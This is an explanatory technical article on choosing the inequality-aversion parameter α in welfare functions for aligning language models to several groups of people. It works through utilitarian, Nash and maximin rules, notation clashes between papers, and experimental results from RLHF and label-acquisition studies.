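# Choosing the inequality-aversion parameter for multi-group AI alignment objectives

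## What does the inequality-aversion parameter do?

The inequality-aversion parameter, α, is part of the training objective of an AI model that must serve several groups of people. It sets how much weight a gain to a poorly served group gets relative to a loss to a well-served one. At α = 0, a unit of benefit counts the same whichever group receives it. As α rises, worse-off groups count for more, and in the limit only the worst-off group counts. Economists have used the parameter for decades to judge income distributions, and by 2022 researchers had applied it to language models shared by people with conflicting views.

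### Why a shared model needs a rule

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to fit a language model to what people want. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe it in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples of the task. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response each person prefers, and fit a reward model, which gives every response a score. The fitting usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

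Pr(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

In the third step, the developers adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores, minus a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The resulting behaviour is a policy, one of many that training could have produced.

The procedure assumes that everyone shares one scale of better and worse. If groups disagree, a single reward model learns a blend of their preferences, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap between the blended reward and a group's own reward. The bound rises as the group's share shrinks and as its tastes grow more distinctive. In their experiment on film reviews, the majority wanted positive text and the minority wanted short text. The trained model wrote very positive sentences and ignored length. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025),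 in *SharedRep-RLHF*, likewise find that using one reward for all annotators favours the dominant groups. Pooling therefore already combines the groups' preferences by a rule that nobody chose, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls an "implicit aggregation rule".

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of what pooling loses. Half of a population values options A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. In the pooled data every pair of options splits fifty-fifty, so a single reward model cannot distinguish the three, and using it may lead to A or C, which leaves half the population with nothing. If the developers record who gave each preference and fit a reward to each half separately, they can see that B gives both halves ½.

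Even with separate rewards, a developer who simply adds them has no reason to pick B, because all three options total 1. The reason has to come from a social welfare function that counts the inequality in A and C against them. A social welfare function is a formula that combines the utilities of all the groups into one score for the policy. A group's utility here is usually the average score that its own reward model gives to the policy's responses.

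### The isoelastic formula

With u_i for the utility of group i, the isoelastic social welfare function is

W = Σ u_i^(1−α) / (1−α), for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1

W = Σ ln u_i, for α = 1

and the best policy is the one with the highest W. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, brought this function to a language model that writes consensus statements for small groups of people with different political opinions. Their reward model works at the level of the individual. It reads one person's written opinion and predicts how far that person would agree with a candidate statement. The language model drafts 16 candidates, and the system keeps the one with the highest welfare. Bakker and colleagues write the function as a kind of average over the n people:

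M = ( (1/n) Σ u_i^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α))

For any given α, W and M rank policies in the same order. M is easier to interpret because it is on the same scale as the utilities. It is the utility level that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the unequal list.

Three cases of the formula have names. At α = 0 it is a plain sum of utilities, called utilitarian welfare. At α = 1 it is a sum of logarithms, which equals the logarithm of the product, so the best policy is the one with the highest product of utilities. This is Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash. As α grows without bound, the smallest utility dominates the sum. With utilities of 0.9 and 0.3 and α = 11, for example, the term for 0.3 is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times as large as the term for 0.9. The limit is maximin welfare, which ranks policies by their lowest utility. Many papers call it egalitarian, or Rawlsian after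 the philosopher John Rawls.

The meaning of the values in between comes from the weight that the formula gives each group. A group's weight is the rate at which W rises as the group's utility rises, in other words the derivative of W with respect to u_i. Differentiating u^(1−α)/(1−α) gives u^(−α). The logarithm has the derivative 1/u, which is the same expression at α = 1. The weight of group A relative to group B is therefore

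u_A^(−α) / u_B^(−α) = (u_A/u_B)^(−α)

Suppose A has three times the utility of B. A small gain to B then counts 3^α times as much as an equal gain to A, so the two gains count equally at α = 0, while B's counts three times as much at α = 1, nine times at α = 2 and 27 times at α = 3. A 1 per cent rise in a group's utility cuts its weight by about α per cent at any level of utility, and this constant elasticity gives the function its name.

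Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) use this weight directly in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, but for a different purpose. With a limited budget for human labels, they must decide whose preferences to ask about next, while an AI system predicts the rest. Utility here measures how accurate a person's labels are. The value of a question is its expected improvement in accuracy, multiplied by a fixed priority for the person and by that person's current utility (plus a small constant) raised to the power −α. Questions to people whose preferences the AI system predicts poorly therefore get more weight, which falls as their labels become more accurate.

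The utilities must be comparable between groups, so that 0.5 for one means the same as 0.5 for another. Bakker and colleagues say they assume this for simplicity. The utilities must also be positive, because the formula's powers and logarithms break down at or below zero. Learned rewards have no natural zero and are often negative, so researchers add a constant. Zhong and colleagues add one large enough to make every reward positive, Ding and colleagues add 0.5, and *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), which applies the formula to several learning agents at once, uses a positive constant ν in the same place. Adding a constant changes the ratio u_A/u_B and therefore every weight.

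### A worked example with three policies

In this example, a developer could train any of three policies, and two groups, A and B, have equal weight. Policy P gives A a utility of 0.90 and B a utility of 0.30. Policy Q gives them 0.75 and 0.42, and policy R gives them 0.52 and 0.50. P has the highest total utility, and R has the smallest gap between the groups. The scores below are values of M.

| α | P (0.90, 0.30) | Q (0.75, 0.42) | R (0.52, 0.50) | Best policy |
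|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 0.600 | 0.585 | 0.510 | P |
| 1 (Nash) | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.510 | Q |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.538 | 0.510 | Q |
| 4 | 0.373 | 0.501 | 0.510 | R |
| ∞ (maximin) | 0.300 | 0.420 | 0.500 | R |

The values of α at which the best policy changes are the switch points. The first is where P and Q score the same:

0.90^(1−α) + 0.30^(1−α) = 0.75^(1−α) + 0.42^(1−α)

A numerical solution gives α ≈ 0.27. The same equation for Q and R gives α ≈ 3.48. P is best when α is below 0.27, Q when α is between 0.27 and 3.48, and R when α is above 3.48.

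The trades between the policies explain why the two points lie so far apart. Going from P to Q lowers A's utility by 0.15 and raises B's by 0.12, so the objective favors the move once a unit of utility for B counts about 1.25 times as much as a unit for A. B is so far behind at that stage that a small α produces this weight. Going from Q to R lowers A's utility by 0.23 and raises B's by only 0.08, so a unit for B must count nearly three times as much. The groups are also closer together by then, which makes the ratio u_A/u_B smaller, so a large α is needed to produce that weight.

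Changing α between two neighboring switch points does not change which policy is chosen. Values of 0.5 and 3 both lead to Q, while 0.2 and 0.3 lead to different models. The switch points depend on the available policies as well as the formula. Without Q, the choice would switch directly from P to R at an α of about 1.1.

They also depend on the weight each group gets before α is applied. Zhong and colleagues point out that weighting groups equally is itself a normative choice. If A has four times as many members and the developer weights the groups by size, the first switch point moves from 0.27 to about 1.92, and the Nash choice becomes P. An α of 1 therefore protects a minority less when groups are weighted by size than when they are weighted equally.

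The added constant has a similar effect. Adding Ding and colleagues' 0.5 to policy P's utilities would change them to 1.40 and 0.80 and cut B's relative weight at α = 1 from 3 to 1.75. Adding any constant above 1.5 to all the utilities gives P a higher product than Q, so the Nash choice is again P. Yet the Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between scores, so people's comparisons would have been just as likely under either constant. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that different constants may lead to different best policies, and state their guarantees for one fixed constant.

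When a policy's results vary from run to run, the designer must also choose where to apply the formula. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, distinguish two options. One applies the welfare function to each run and averages the scores, which suits cases where a single run matters. The other averages each group's rewards over many runs and then applies the function once, which suits repeated use. Suppose a policy gives the two groups either 1.00 and 0.20 or 0.20 and 1.00, with equal probability. At α = 1, the policy beats P, Q and R if rewards are averaged first, because each group averages 0.60. If each run is scored first, the policy gets 0.447 and loses to all three.

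### The exponential family

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use a different function, the log-sum-exp. With a parameter k that rises with inequality aversion, it reads

W = −(1/k) ln( (1/n) Σ exp(−k·u_i) )

At k = 0 it becomes the plain average, and as k grows it approaches the lowest utility, so its two ends match those of the isoelastic family. The path between them is different. Differentiating as before gives the weight of A relative to B:

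exp(−k(u_A − u_B))

Here the weights depend on the absolute difference between the groups, whereas the isoelastic weights depend on the ratio. Groups at 0.90 and 0.30 have the same relative weights as groups at 10.90 and 10.30, which the isoelastic formula would treat as almost equal.

The exponential function avoids the problem with the constant, because adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change its ranking. It also allows negative utilities. However, it is sensitive to scale. If a developer doubles all the rewards, the isoelastic ranking doesn't change, but the exponential function behaves as if k had doubled. A value of k can therefore be interpreted only if the units of the reward are known, whereas α has no units. For the three policies above, the exponential function switches from P to Q at k ≈ 0.48 and from Q to R at k ≈ 6.5. If every utility is multiplied by ten, it switches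 at 0.048 and 0.65 instead.

No single formula converts k into α. The two weights can agree at a particular pair of utilities, when k(u_A − u_B) = α ln(u_A/u_B), but they differ once the utilities change. No value of k gives Nash welfare either. The two families satisfy different axioms, since the α family's ranking is unchanged when all utilities are multiplied by the same positive factor, and the k family's is unchanged when the same constant is added to all of them. Park and colleagues note that their theoretical results extend to both families.

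### One symbol, several meanings

Papers use different notation for inequality aversion, and misreading it can reverse a result. The most common alternative to α is the exponent of the power mean, p = 1 − α, which falls as inequality aversion rises. Kim and colleagues use p, as does *Optimal Voting* (2026), a paper on voting rules. Ding and colleagues call the same exponent ρ, so their setting of ρ = −5 is equivalent to α = 6. Zhong and colleagues call the exponent α, so a higher α in their paper means less inequality aversion. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), which is about when a generative AI tool should ask its user a question, uses γ for the inequality-aversion parameter.

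Park and colleagues also call the parameter α, but its sign is the opposite of k's, so minus infinity gives the minimum and plus infinity gives the maximum. *APPA* (2026), a method for RLHF on data that stays with each group, uses the same convention.

| Work | Symbol | Utilitarian | Nash | Maximin | Conversion | Meaning of "1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues | α | 0 | 1 | ∞ | none needed | Nash |
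| *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* | α | 0 | 1 | ∞ | none needed | Nash |
| *When to Ask a Question* | γ | 0 | 1 | ∞ | α = γ | Nash |
| Zhong and colleagues | α | 1 | 0 | −∞ | α = 1 − their α | utilitarian |
| Kim and colleagues | p | 1 | 0 | −∞ | α = 1 − p | utilitarian |
| *Optimal Voting* | p | 1 | 0 | −∞ | α = 1 − p | utilitarian |
| Ding and colleagues | ρ | 1 | 0 | −∞ | α = 1 − ρ | utilitarian |
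| Park and colleagues | α | 0 | none | −∞ | k = −(their α) | inequality-seeking |
| *APPA* | α | 0 | none | −∞ | k = −(their α) | inequality-seeking |

The table omits two other uses of α that could mislead readers. Kim and colleagues use α for how close a policy comes to the best achievable welfare, so an α of 0.60 in their paper means a policy is guaranteed to reach at least 60 per cent of the optimum and has nothing to do with inequality. Park and colleagues also write the power-mean family in an appendix with α as its exponent, where an α of 1 is utilitarian rather than inequality-seeking as in their main text.

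An inequality-seeking objective gives the better-off group more weight. In Park and colleagues' formula with α = 1, a small gain to group A under policy P counts 1.82 times as much as the same gain to B. *Optimal Voting* includes the far end of this range, where only the best-off person counts, and says that it largely represents unfairness. In Park and colleagues' family, a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person raises the score only when their α is negative. At zero the transfer makes no difference, and above zero it lowers the score, although they list the principle that such transfers are improvements among the family's properties.

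Suppose a fourth policy, S, gives group A a utility of 1.00 and group B a utility of 0.15, for a total of 1.15. A developer who reads in a paper that the right setting is "α = 1" would then choose a different policy depending on the paper's notation. In Bakker and colleagues' notation, the setting selects Q, which has the highest product, 0.315. In Zhong and colleagues', it selects P, which has the highest total, 1.20. In Park and colleagues', it selects S, because the sum of exponentials is 3.88 for S and 3.81 for P, even though S is the worst of the four for group B and only the third best in total.

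## Which fixed values have alignment papers chosen, and why?

Alignment papers that fix a value of α tend to use one of the three named rules: utilitarian (0), Nash (1) or maximin (∞). The reasons they give range from readability to moral principle, and few are longer than a sentence or two.

### The utilitarian rule in consensus writing

In 2022, Bakker and colleagues used α = 0 for the main results of their consensus-writing model, citing "ease of interpretation". At α = 0, the welfare score is the average predicted agreement in the group. They do not claim that average agreement is the right goal for a group that disagrees.

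Bakker and colleagues' system would have allowed any other value of α. Its reward model scores each person separately, so a developer can change α after training without retraining anything. They recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, sorted them into 746 small groups and had them write opinions on questions such as whether to lower the speed limit. The participants then rated their agreement with the model's statements on a seven-point scale. To prepare for different values of α, Bakker and colleagues drew it at random from a log-normal distribution, which covers all positive numbers, while collecting training data, and showed participants the statements that ranked highest under different draws.

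They also tested whether the value of α made any difference. The same trained model selected statements at α = 0 (utilitarian), 1 (Nash) and ∞ (maximin), and people rated the results. The researchers used those ratings to compute each group's welfare under all three measures. None of the rules selected the statements that scored best on its own measure, as each should have if α worked as intended. In the only pairwise comparison distinguishable from chance, the utilitarian statements had higher maximin welfare than the maximin statements, the opposite of the intended effect.

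Bakker and colleagues suspect that the utilitarian rule was already raising the agreement of the least satisfied people, which left the other rules little to add. One of their examples shows how this can happen. Four people gave opinions on banning smoking in the home, then rated statements from several models. Sorted from lowest to highest, the ratings were 3, 5, 7 and 7 for the utilitarian system's statement, 2, 4, 4 and 6 for a version without the selection step, and 2, 3, 3 and 6 for a model that had only seen a few examples in its prompt. The utilitarian system's statement is ahead at every position, so it wins at every α. These statements come from different models rather than from different values of α, but the same thing can happen among the 16 drafts of a single model. If one draft is ahead at every position, it is selected at every α, so there is no switch point.

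Prediction error could also have contributed. The maximin rule uses only the lowest predicted agreement, so one bad prediction can decide the choice, while an average reduces the effect of such errors. Either way, the null result applies to a choice among 16 short drafts that one model wrote after being given everyone's opinions, so it doesn't show that α makes no difference when training changes the model itself.

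### Nash welfare as a middle position

*Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the paper now called *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, uses Nash welfare, α = 1, as its main rule. The paper is theoretical and studies how an algorithm can learn one policy from a fixed set of pairwise comparisons supplied by several parties, each with a separate reward function. Zhong, Deng and colleagues describe Bakker and colleagues' null result as "a special case of a particular data distribution". They also object that Bakker and colleagues ignored the zero point of each person's utility, which affects what counts as an acceptable agreement.

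The argument in the first version comes from bargaining theory. The algorithm subtracts from each party's rewards the lowest reward that any available response would give that party, then maximizes the product of the remaining gains. Doubling one party's rewards doubles every option's score, and a constant added to them disappears in the subtraction, so neither changes the choice. A party therefore cannot dominate just by having a reward model that produces larger numbers. Zhong and colleagues add that, under a convexity assumption, each of M parties is guaranteed its minimum reward plus at least 1/M of its largest possible gain, so with two parties, each gets at least halfway from its worst outcome to its best.

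For the policies P (0.90, 0.30), Q (0.75, 0.42) and R (0.52, 0.50) from the worked example, the method subtracts each group's minimum, which is 0.52 for A and 0.30 for B. P and R each leave one group with no gain, so their products are zero and the method picks Q. But because the result depends on these minimums, adding a policy that nobody would choose can change it. If the developer could also train a policy giving A 0.60 and B nothing, which is worse for both groups than P or Q, B's minimum would fall to zero. The product would then be 0.38 × 0.30 = 0.114 for P and 0.23 × 0.42 = 0.097 for Q, so the method would pick P.

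In the revised version, Zhong and colleagues instead add one constant to every party's reward, so the protection against changes in a single party's scale no longer holds. They now justify making Nash welfare primary by saying that it balances total welfare against protection from severe imbalance. This is a reason to choose a value between the extremes, but not a reason to prefer α = 1 (Nash welfare) to α = 0.5 or α = 2. In the worked example, all three values select Q.

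They also ask whether some rules are harder to learn from data than others. Suppose there are M parties, each supplying n comparisons, that d features describe the responses, and that the parties' rewards depend on only r underlying dimensions. Under the utilitarian rule and under the maximin rule, the learned policy falls short of the best possible welfare by at most a constant times

C* · √( (1/n) · ( r² + (d·r²·log d)/M + log(M/δ) ) )

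with probability at least 1 − δ. C* is smaller when the comparisons cover the best policy's responses well. Every term shrinks at the rate 1/√n, so a developer who wants to halve the bound needs about four times as many comparisons. Nash welfare has the same statistical rate, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that the choice of rule mainly affects the social goal, with little effect on how hard the rewards are to learn.

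This removes one practical argument for any particular α, with two qualifications. In the first version, the utilitarian rule placed weaker requirements on the data because the algorithm did not have to estimate each party's worst response. Also, each bound measures the shortfall in that rule's own welfare score, so equal rates do not mean that a given group loses equally under each rule.

The revised version includes a simulation with 24 artificial parties in three clusters. The method achieved higher Nash welfare than either pooling everyone's comparisons or estimating each party's reward separately. The simulation tests how the algorithm learns rewards, so it provides no evidence that 1 is a better value than 0 or ∞.

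### Two papers at the maximin end

Chakraborty and colleagues chose α = ∞ in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They cite the economist Amartya Sen for the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which they state as maximizing the minimum utility of all individuals. They do not argue for this rule over others, and they call their proposal "One Possibility" in its heading.

Their algorithm applies the rule directly by computing every group's average reward under the current policy in each round, then updating the policy to raise the lowest one. If group membership is unknown, the algorithm first infers it by assigning each user to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refitting the models on their assigned users, and repeating. In the experiments, all users were in the right group after four rounds of sorting.

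The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, with GPT-4 in place of human annotators. The researchers built pairs of user groups with different preferences and trained single-reward models at several ratios of one group to the other. As the ratio went from 1:1 to 10:1, the single-reward model's accuracy on the minority's preferences fell from 70 to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The next table gives the final models' win rates against the original Tulu2-7B for each group in one pair, as judged by GPT-4, and the simple average of the two rates.

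| Training | Majority group (%) | Minority group (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 57.5 | 60.0 | 58.8 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 54.0 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 50.9 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 51.4 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 50.1 |

The maximin model has the highest minority win rate, as intended. It also has the highest average, and the same is true for the other two pairs of groups that Chakraborty and colleagues tested. A utilitarian who weighted the groups equally would therefore also choose it from these five models. The experiment supports learning separate rewards, but it cannot show that α = ∞ is better than α = 0, because none of the models maximizes the sum of the separate rewards. With only 50 prompts, sampling error alone is also about seven percentage points for each win rate.

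*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also uses maximin, but with a different training method. It builds on direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The loss on a comparison is low when the trained model gives the preferred answer a higher probability, relative to the rejected one, than the starting model does. The method computes this loss for each group and minimizes the largest.

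In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for every group and updates it at each step:

weight_g ← weight_g × exp(η × loss_g)

It then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. The full rule also corrects for group size, and η sets how fast the weights change. A group whose loss stays high gains weight, so it counts more in the next update to the model. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, for a simplified model in which only the last layer changes, the worst group's loss approaches its optimum at a rate of 1/√T after T steps.

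They tested a close variant with a squared loss on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Gemma-2B, a small open model. For each question, they treated the country's most common answer as the preferred response and a random other answer as the rejected one. Compared with the same training without group weights, the method lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-served country. It gave extra weight to two countries whose answers the model already predicted badly before preference training.

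Ramesh and colleagues choose α = ∞ because they think performance should be equitable, so that no group suffers from biases or imbalances in the training data. This is easier to achieve in their survey experiment because the prompt names the country, so the model can give one answer for Japan and another for Nigeria. The countries compete only for the model's limited capacity and training effort. A developer whose model must give everyone the same answer faces a harder conflict, and the experiment is weak precedent for choosing α = ∞ in that case.

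Ramesh and colleagues are also the most open about the drawbacks. They concede that the maximin objective "might be overly conservative" and could lower average performance, and they report no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn. An appendix offers a compromise objective, with a parameter that balances the worst group's performance against the average. They leave tuning that parameter to future work, so the developer again has to choose a value without guidance.

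### Practice in 2025 and 2026

A developer looking for precedents in later work could easily misread Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*. They treat rewards as a resource to share out and maximize

U + α·F

where U measures how well the rewards separate preferred from rejected responses and F measures how evenly the rewards are spread. Their α is the weight on a fairness term. At zero it switches the term off, but a value of 1 has no connection with Nash welfare. The recipients are usually types of data as well. In their main example, an ordinary reward model gives quite different scores to "helpful" and "harmless" data, and the fairness term brings the two distributions closer together. Ouyang and colleagues note that this differs from the usual concern with social bias, although the recipients could be, for instance, genders.

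Raising the weight on an evenness term also has a different effect from raising inequality aversion. One version of F is proportional to Jain's index, a measure from the literature on resource allocation:

J = (Σ a_i)² / (n · Σ a_i²)

Here a_i is what recipient i gets. The index is 1 when all n recipients get the same amount, and multiplying every amount by the same number leaves it unchanged. Policy R, with utilities of 0.52 and 0.50, scores 0.9996, while a policy that gives both groups 0.10 scores 1. A developer who added this index to the average utility and kept raising its weight would eventually choose the second policy, although both groups would be far better off under R. Maximizing the isoelastic formula never leads to that choice, even in the maximin limit, because at every α a gain to one group with no loss to the other cannot lower the score.

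*When to Ask a Question*, from May 2026, addresses the problem that a chatbot tends to follow majority taste when it guesses what users want instead of asking. It uses the isoelastic formula and describes α = 0, 1 and ∞ as natural choices, but commits to none. The researchers favor this family because its parameter can reflect "different ethical or policy priorities", which leaves the value to whoever deploys the system. They use the utilitarian case as the baseline, then show how the best number of questions changes with α.

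One experiment used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and counted each person's top two as liked. The system asks each user about k kinds and guesses the rest. A user's utility is 10, minus 0.3 for each question and 1 for each wrong guess. The best k is 4 at α = 0, 9 at α = 5 and 10 at α = 10. Asking four questions gives the highest average utility but serves people with unusual tastes worse. Asking about all ten kinds gives everyone a utility of exactly 7.

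In the paper's theoretical model, extreme inequality aversion has the opposite effect, and the best number of questions eventually falls to zero as α grows. This happens because each question lowers utility as much as a wrong guess. If a user has n preferences and the system asks about k and gets all the others wrong, the user's utility is n − k − (n − k) = 0 whatever the value of k, so questions cannot raise this minimum. A system built to maximize maximin welfare would thus ask everything or nothing depending on how annoying a question is relative to a mistake, which means α determines the system's behavior only once the units of utility are fixed.

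### Convenience, tractability or ethics?

| Work | Task | Groups | α in common notation | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues | Writing consensus statements | Small groups of UK participants | 0 in main results; 1 and ∞ in an appendix | Ease of interpretation |
| Zhong and colleagues | Theory of learning one policy from several parties' comparisons | Abstract parties; 24 simulated ones | 1; 0 and ∞ as alternatives | First version: insensitivity to each party's scale and zero point, and a middle position. Revision: balance between total welfare and severe imbalance |
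| Chakraborty and colleagues | Film reviews and general instructions | Simulated majority and minority | ∞ | Egalitarian rule from social choice theory |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Predicting survey answers | Five countries | ∞ | Equitable performance despite imbalanced data |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training reward models and language models | Mostly types of data | None; their α weights a fairness term | Not applicable |
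| *When to Ask a Question* | Deciding how many questions to ask a user | Individual users with majority or minority tastes | None fixed; 0, 1 and ∞ named | Left to ethical or policy priorities |

Only Bakker and colleagues give convenience as their reason, but it probably influenced other papers' choices too. The chosen values all have names and simple formulas, and no paper in the table uses 0.5 or 3. The named values are reference points on a continuous scale, and the values between them are mathematically just as acceptable.

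Tractability seems to have mattered less. Zhong and colleagues derive the same statistical rate for all three rules, and Ramesh and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges but don't give this as a reason to prefer maximin. The closest thing to a technical argument for one value is the insensitivity to scale in the first version of Zhong and colleagues' paper, which addresses a difficulty with learned rewards. But it depends on identifying each party's worst outcome, and the revised method doesn't use it.

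Ethical language appears mainly in the papers that choose maximin, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Concern for badly served minorities is a reason to set α above zero, and maximin goes much further than that. It ranks a policy with utilities of 0.31 and 0.31 above P, with 0.90 and 0.30, even though switching from P would lower group A's utility by 0.59 and raise group B's by only 0.01. At α = 4 the objective still ranks P higher, since M is 0.37 for P and 0.31 for the alternative. Neither maximin paper defends a trade of that kind or bases its choice on evidence about how much the people affected would be willing to give up.

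## What happens when papers vary the value or let training adjust it?

Bakker and colleagues tried three values of α and found almost no difference between them. Other researchers have also compared values, and some newer methods adjust the groups' weights during training. These experiments are more useful for judging when α matters than for choosing its value.

### Comparing several fixed values

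Park and colleagues propose the whole exponential family without choosing one member. *APPA* reports that they manually set their parameter to −∞, −1, 0, 1 and +∞ on a text-summarization task. In terms of k, these values are ∞, 1, 0, −1 and −∞. Only the first two make the objective inequality-averse, and the third gives the plain average.

The only value between the average and the minimum is therefore k = 1, and its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. For policies P, Q and R from the worked example, k = 0 selects P, k = 1 selects Q and k = ∞ selects R. If every utility is ten times as large, k = 1 selects R instead, and none of the settings selects Q. Park and colleagues assume only that rewards lie between −R_max and R_max for some R_max, so a developer who copies the five values should first check how far apart the groups' rewards usually are.

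In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) compared the utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules on a public-health problem. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends health information to mothers by automated voice message, and its health workers phone a limited number of mothers each week to keep them listening. In the simulations, a planner could assign 210 of these phone calls a week among 2,100 mothers for 12 weeks. The listening records were real, but the researchers generated the effects of the phone calls artificially because real ones were too rare to estimate those effects well.

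A health worker might ask the planner to prioritize both low-income and older mothers. A language model writes 20 candidate reward functions, short pieces of code that set the value of each mother's engagement for the planner. A separate program simulates each candidate and scores it on both parts of the request, and the welfare function selects one. The table gives the average results over 180 cases, as percentage changes in engagement from the planner's default. The last column is the first minus the second.

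| Rule | Sum of both groups' changes | Group with the smaller change | Group with the larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (α = 0) | 21.5 | 2.2 | 19.3 |
| Nash (α = 1) | 20.6 | 2.1 | 18.5 |
| Maximin (α = ∞) | 11.5 | 2.1 | 9.4 |

Moving from the utilitarian rule to maximin halved the gain of the better-served group and did nothing for the other. But the program that selected the candidates used a different measure from the table's. It scored each half of the request with a reward function the language model had written for that half, while the table counts only mothers in the most extreme category, such as the lowest income bracket. When Verma and colleagues widened "low" and "high" to cover three categories, maximin did better than the utilitarian rule both for the worse-served group (a change of −2.0 per cent against −4.4) and in the sum (−0.4 against −3.4). The same choices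 can make maximin look wasteful or clearly superior, depending on who is counted in each group.

A result on fully artificial data also points to the scoring. The Nash rule left the worse-served group at −4.1 per cent, compared with −2.3 under the utilitarian rule. The welfare formula cannot cause this with two groups, because the utilitarian choice has the highest total, and if it also had the higher minimum, the Nash rule would select it too. The reversal must come from the difference between the two measures, from sampling error (about one percentage point for each figure) or from the way the scores enter the formula. The scores are changes from a default, so both can be negative, which makes their product positive. Unless a developer first shifts the scores above zero, the Nash rule can favor a candidate that harms both groups.

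Verma and colleagues also prove a limit on how much welfare can be lost to noisy scores. If every score is between c and 1/c times its true value, the selected candidate's welfare is at most a fraction 1 − c² below the best available. At c = 0.9, the loss is at most 19 per cent. The bound is the same for every α from 0 to ∞, so it gives no reason to prefer one value of α.

### Buying labels at α = 0 and α = 6

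Ding and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in October 2026 by running Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, their method for allocating a labeling budget, at α = 0 and α = 6. The main experiments use personas, which are simulated users with written profiles and known preferences between pairs of responses. A small language model predicts each persona's choices. The persona's utility is 1 minus the average squared error of those predictions, and acquiring a true label reduces the error on that comparison to zero.

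The method has to estimate this benefit before it sees the label. If the small model gives a response a probability p of being preferred, and three other models give it an average probability q, the estimated error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The method buys the label with the largest estimated gain in welfare, raises that persona's estimated utility, and repeats until it has bought labels for 20 per cent of the comparisons. Ding and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the best set of labels to buy for the estimated objective. They then fine-tune the small model on the purchased labels, using its own predictions for the rest.

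When every persona had equal priority, raising α from 0 to 6 increased the utility of the worst-served tenth by 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points in the four main datasets. The method's lead over the strongest competing way of choosing labels was at least 3.18 points for the same tenth, so finding incorrect predictions mattered more than ten times as much as the value of α.

The effect on the trained policy was even smaller. Ding and colleagues trained models on two datasets under four combinations of α and priority for a designated group. For personas included in training, each measure of utility varied by at most 0.13 points. Scores for personas held out of training varied somewhat more in one dataset, where the worst-served tenth scored 80.68 at α = 0 with equal priorities and 80.98 at α = 6 with priority for the designated group.

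Part of the explanation is that α affects only which labels the method acquires. The fine-tuning loss gives every comparison the same weight, so the training step remains utilitarian. There was also little room for improvement, since even replacing all of the model's predictions with true labels raised the average utility of the personas in training by only 1.4 to 1.9 points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what α would do in a shared model's training objective.

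### Why a large α can have a small effect

An α of 6 sounds extreme, but its effect depends on how far apart the utilities are. In Ding and colleagues' Africa dataset, the average persona started with a utility of 0.819 and the worst-served tenth averaged 0.771. After adding the paper's constant of 0.5, the weight of a persona at the lower level relative to one at the higher level is

(1.319 / 1.271)⁶ ≈ 1.25

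The method favours the worse-served persona only mildly, far less than maximin would. It would choose a label for that persona over one for the other persona if the first label removed at least 80 per cent as much error as the second.

More generally, the logarithm of the relative weight is α ln(u_A/u_B). When the two utilities are close, this is roughly α times the gap between them as a fraction of their average. With a gap of 4 per cent, α must therefore be about 18 before the worse-off group gets double weight. The next table compares the relative weights for policy P from the worked example with those for Ding and colleagues' personas.

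| Utilities | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.30 (policy P) | 3.00 | 9.00 | 729 |
| 0.819 and 0.771 (no constant) | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.44 |
| 1.319 and 1.271 (constant of 0.5 added) | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.25 |

The added constant accounts for some of the weakness. Ding and colleagues found that raising it from 0.1 to 1.0, at α = 6 and with double priority for a designated group, lowered the utility of the worst-served tenth by 0.23 to 0.39 points. This is at least as large as the effect of changing α from 0 to 6, although that test used equal priorities. They therefore treat the constant as part of the objective.

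The utilitarian setting (α = 0) also helped the people whom a higher α is meant to protect. Badly predicted personas have larger errors to remove, so labels for them are often the best ones to buy even at α = 0. In the Africa data, buying labels at α = 0 raised the score of the worst-served tenth by 10.5 points and the average by 8.5. Bakker and colleagues suspected that the utilitarian rule in their consensus experiment had a similar effect.

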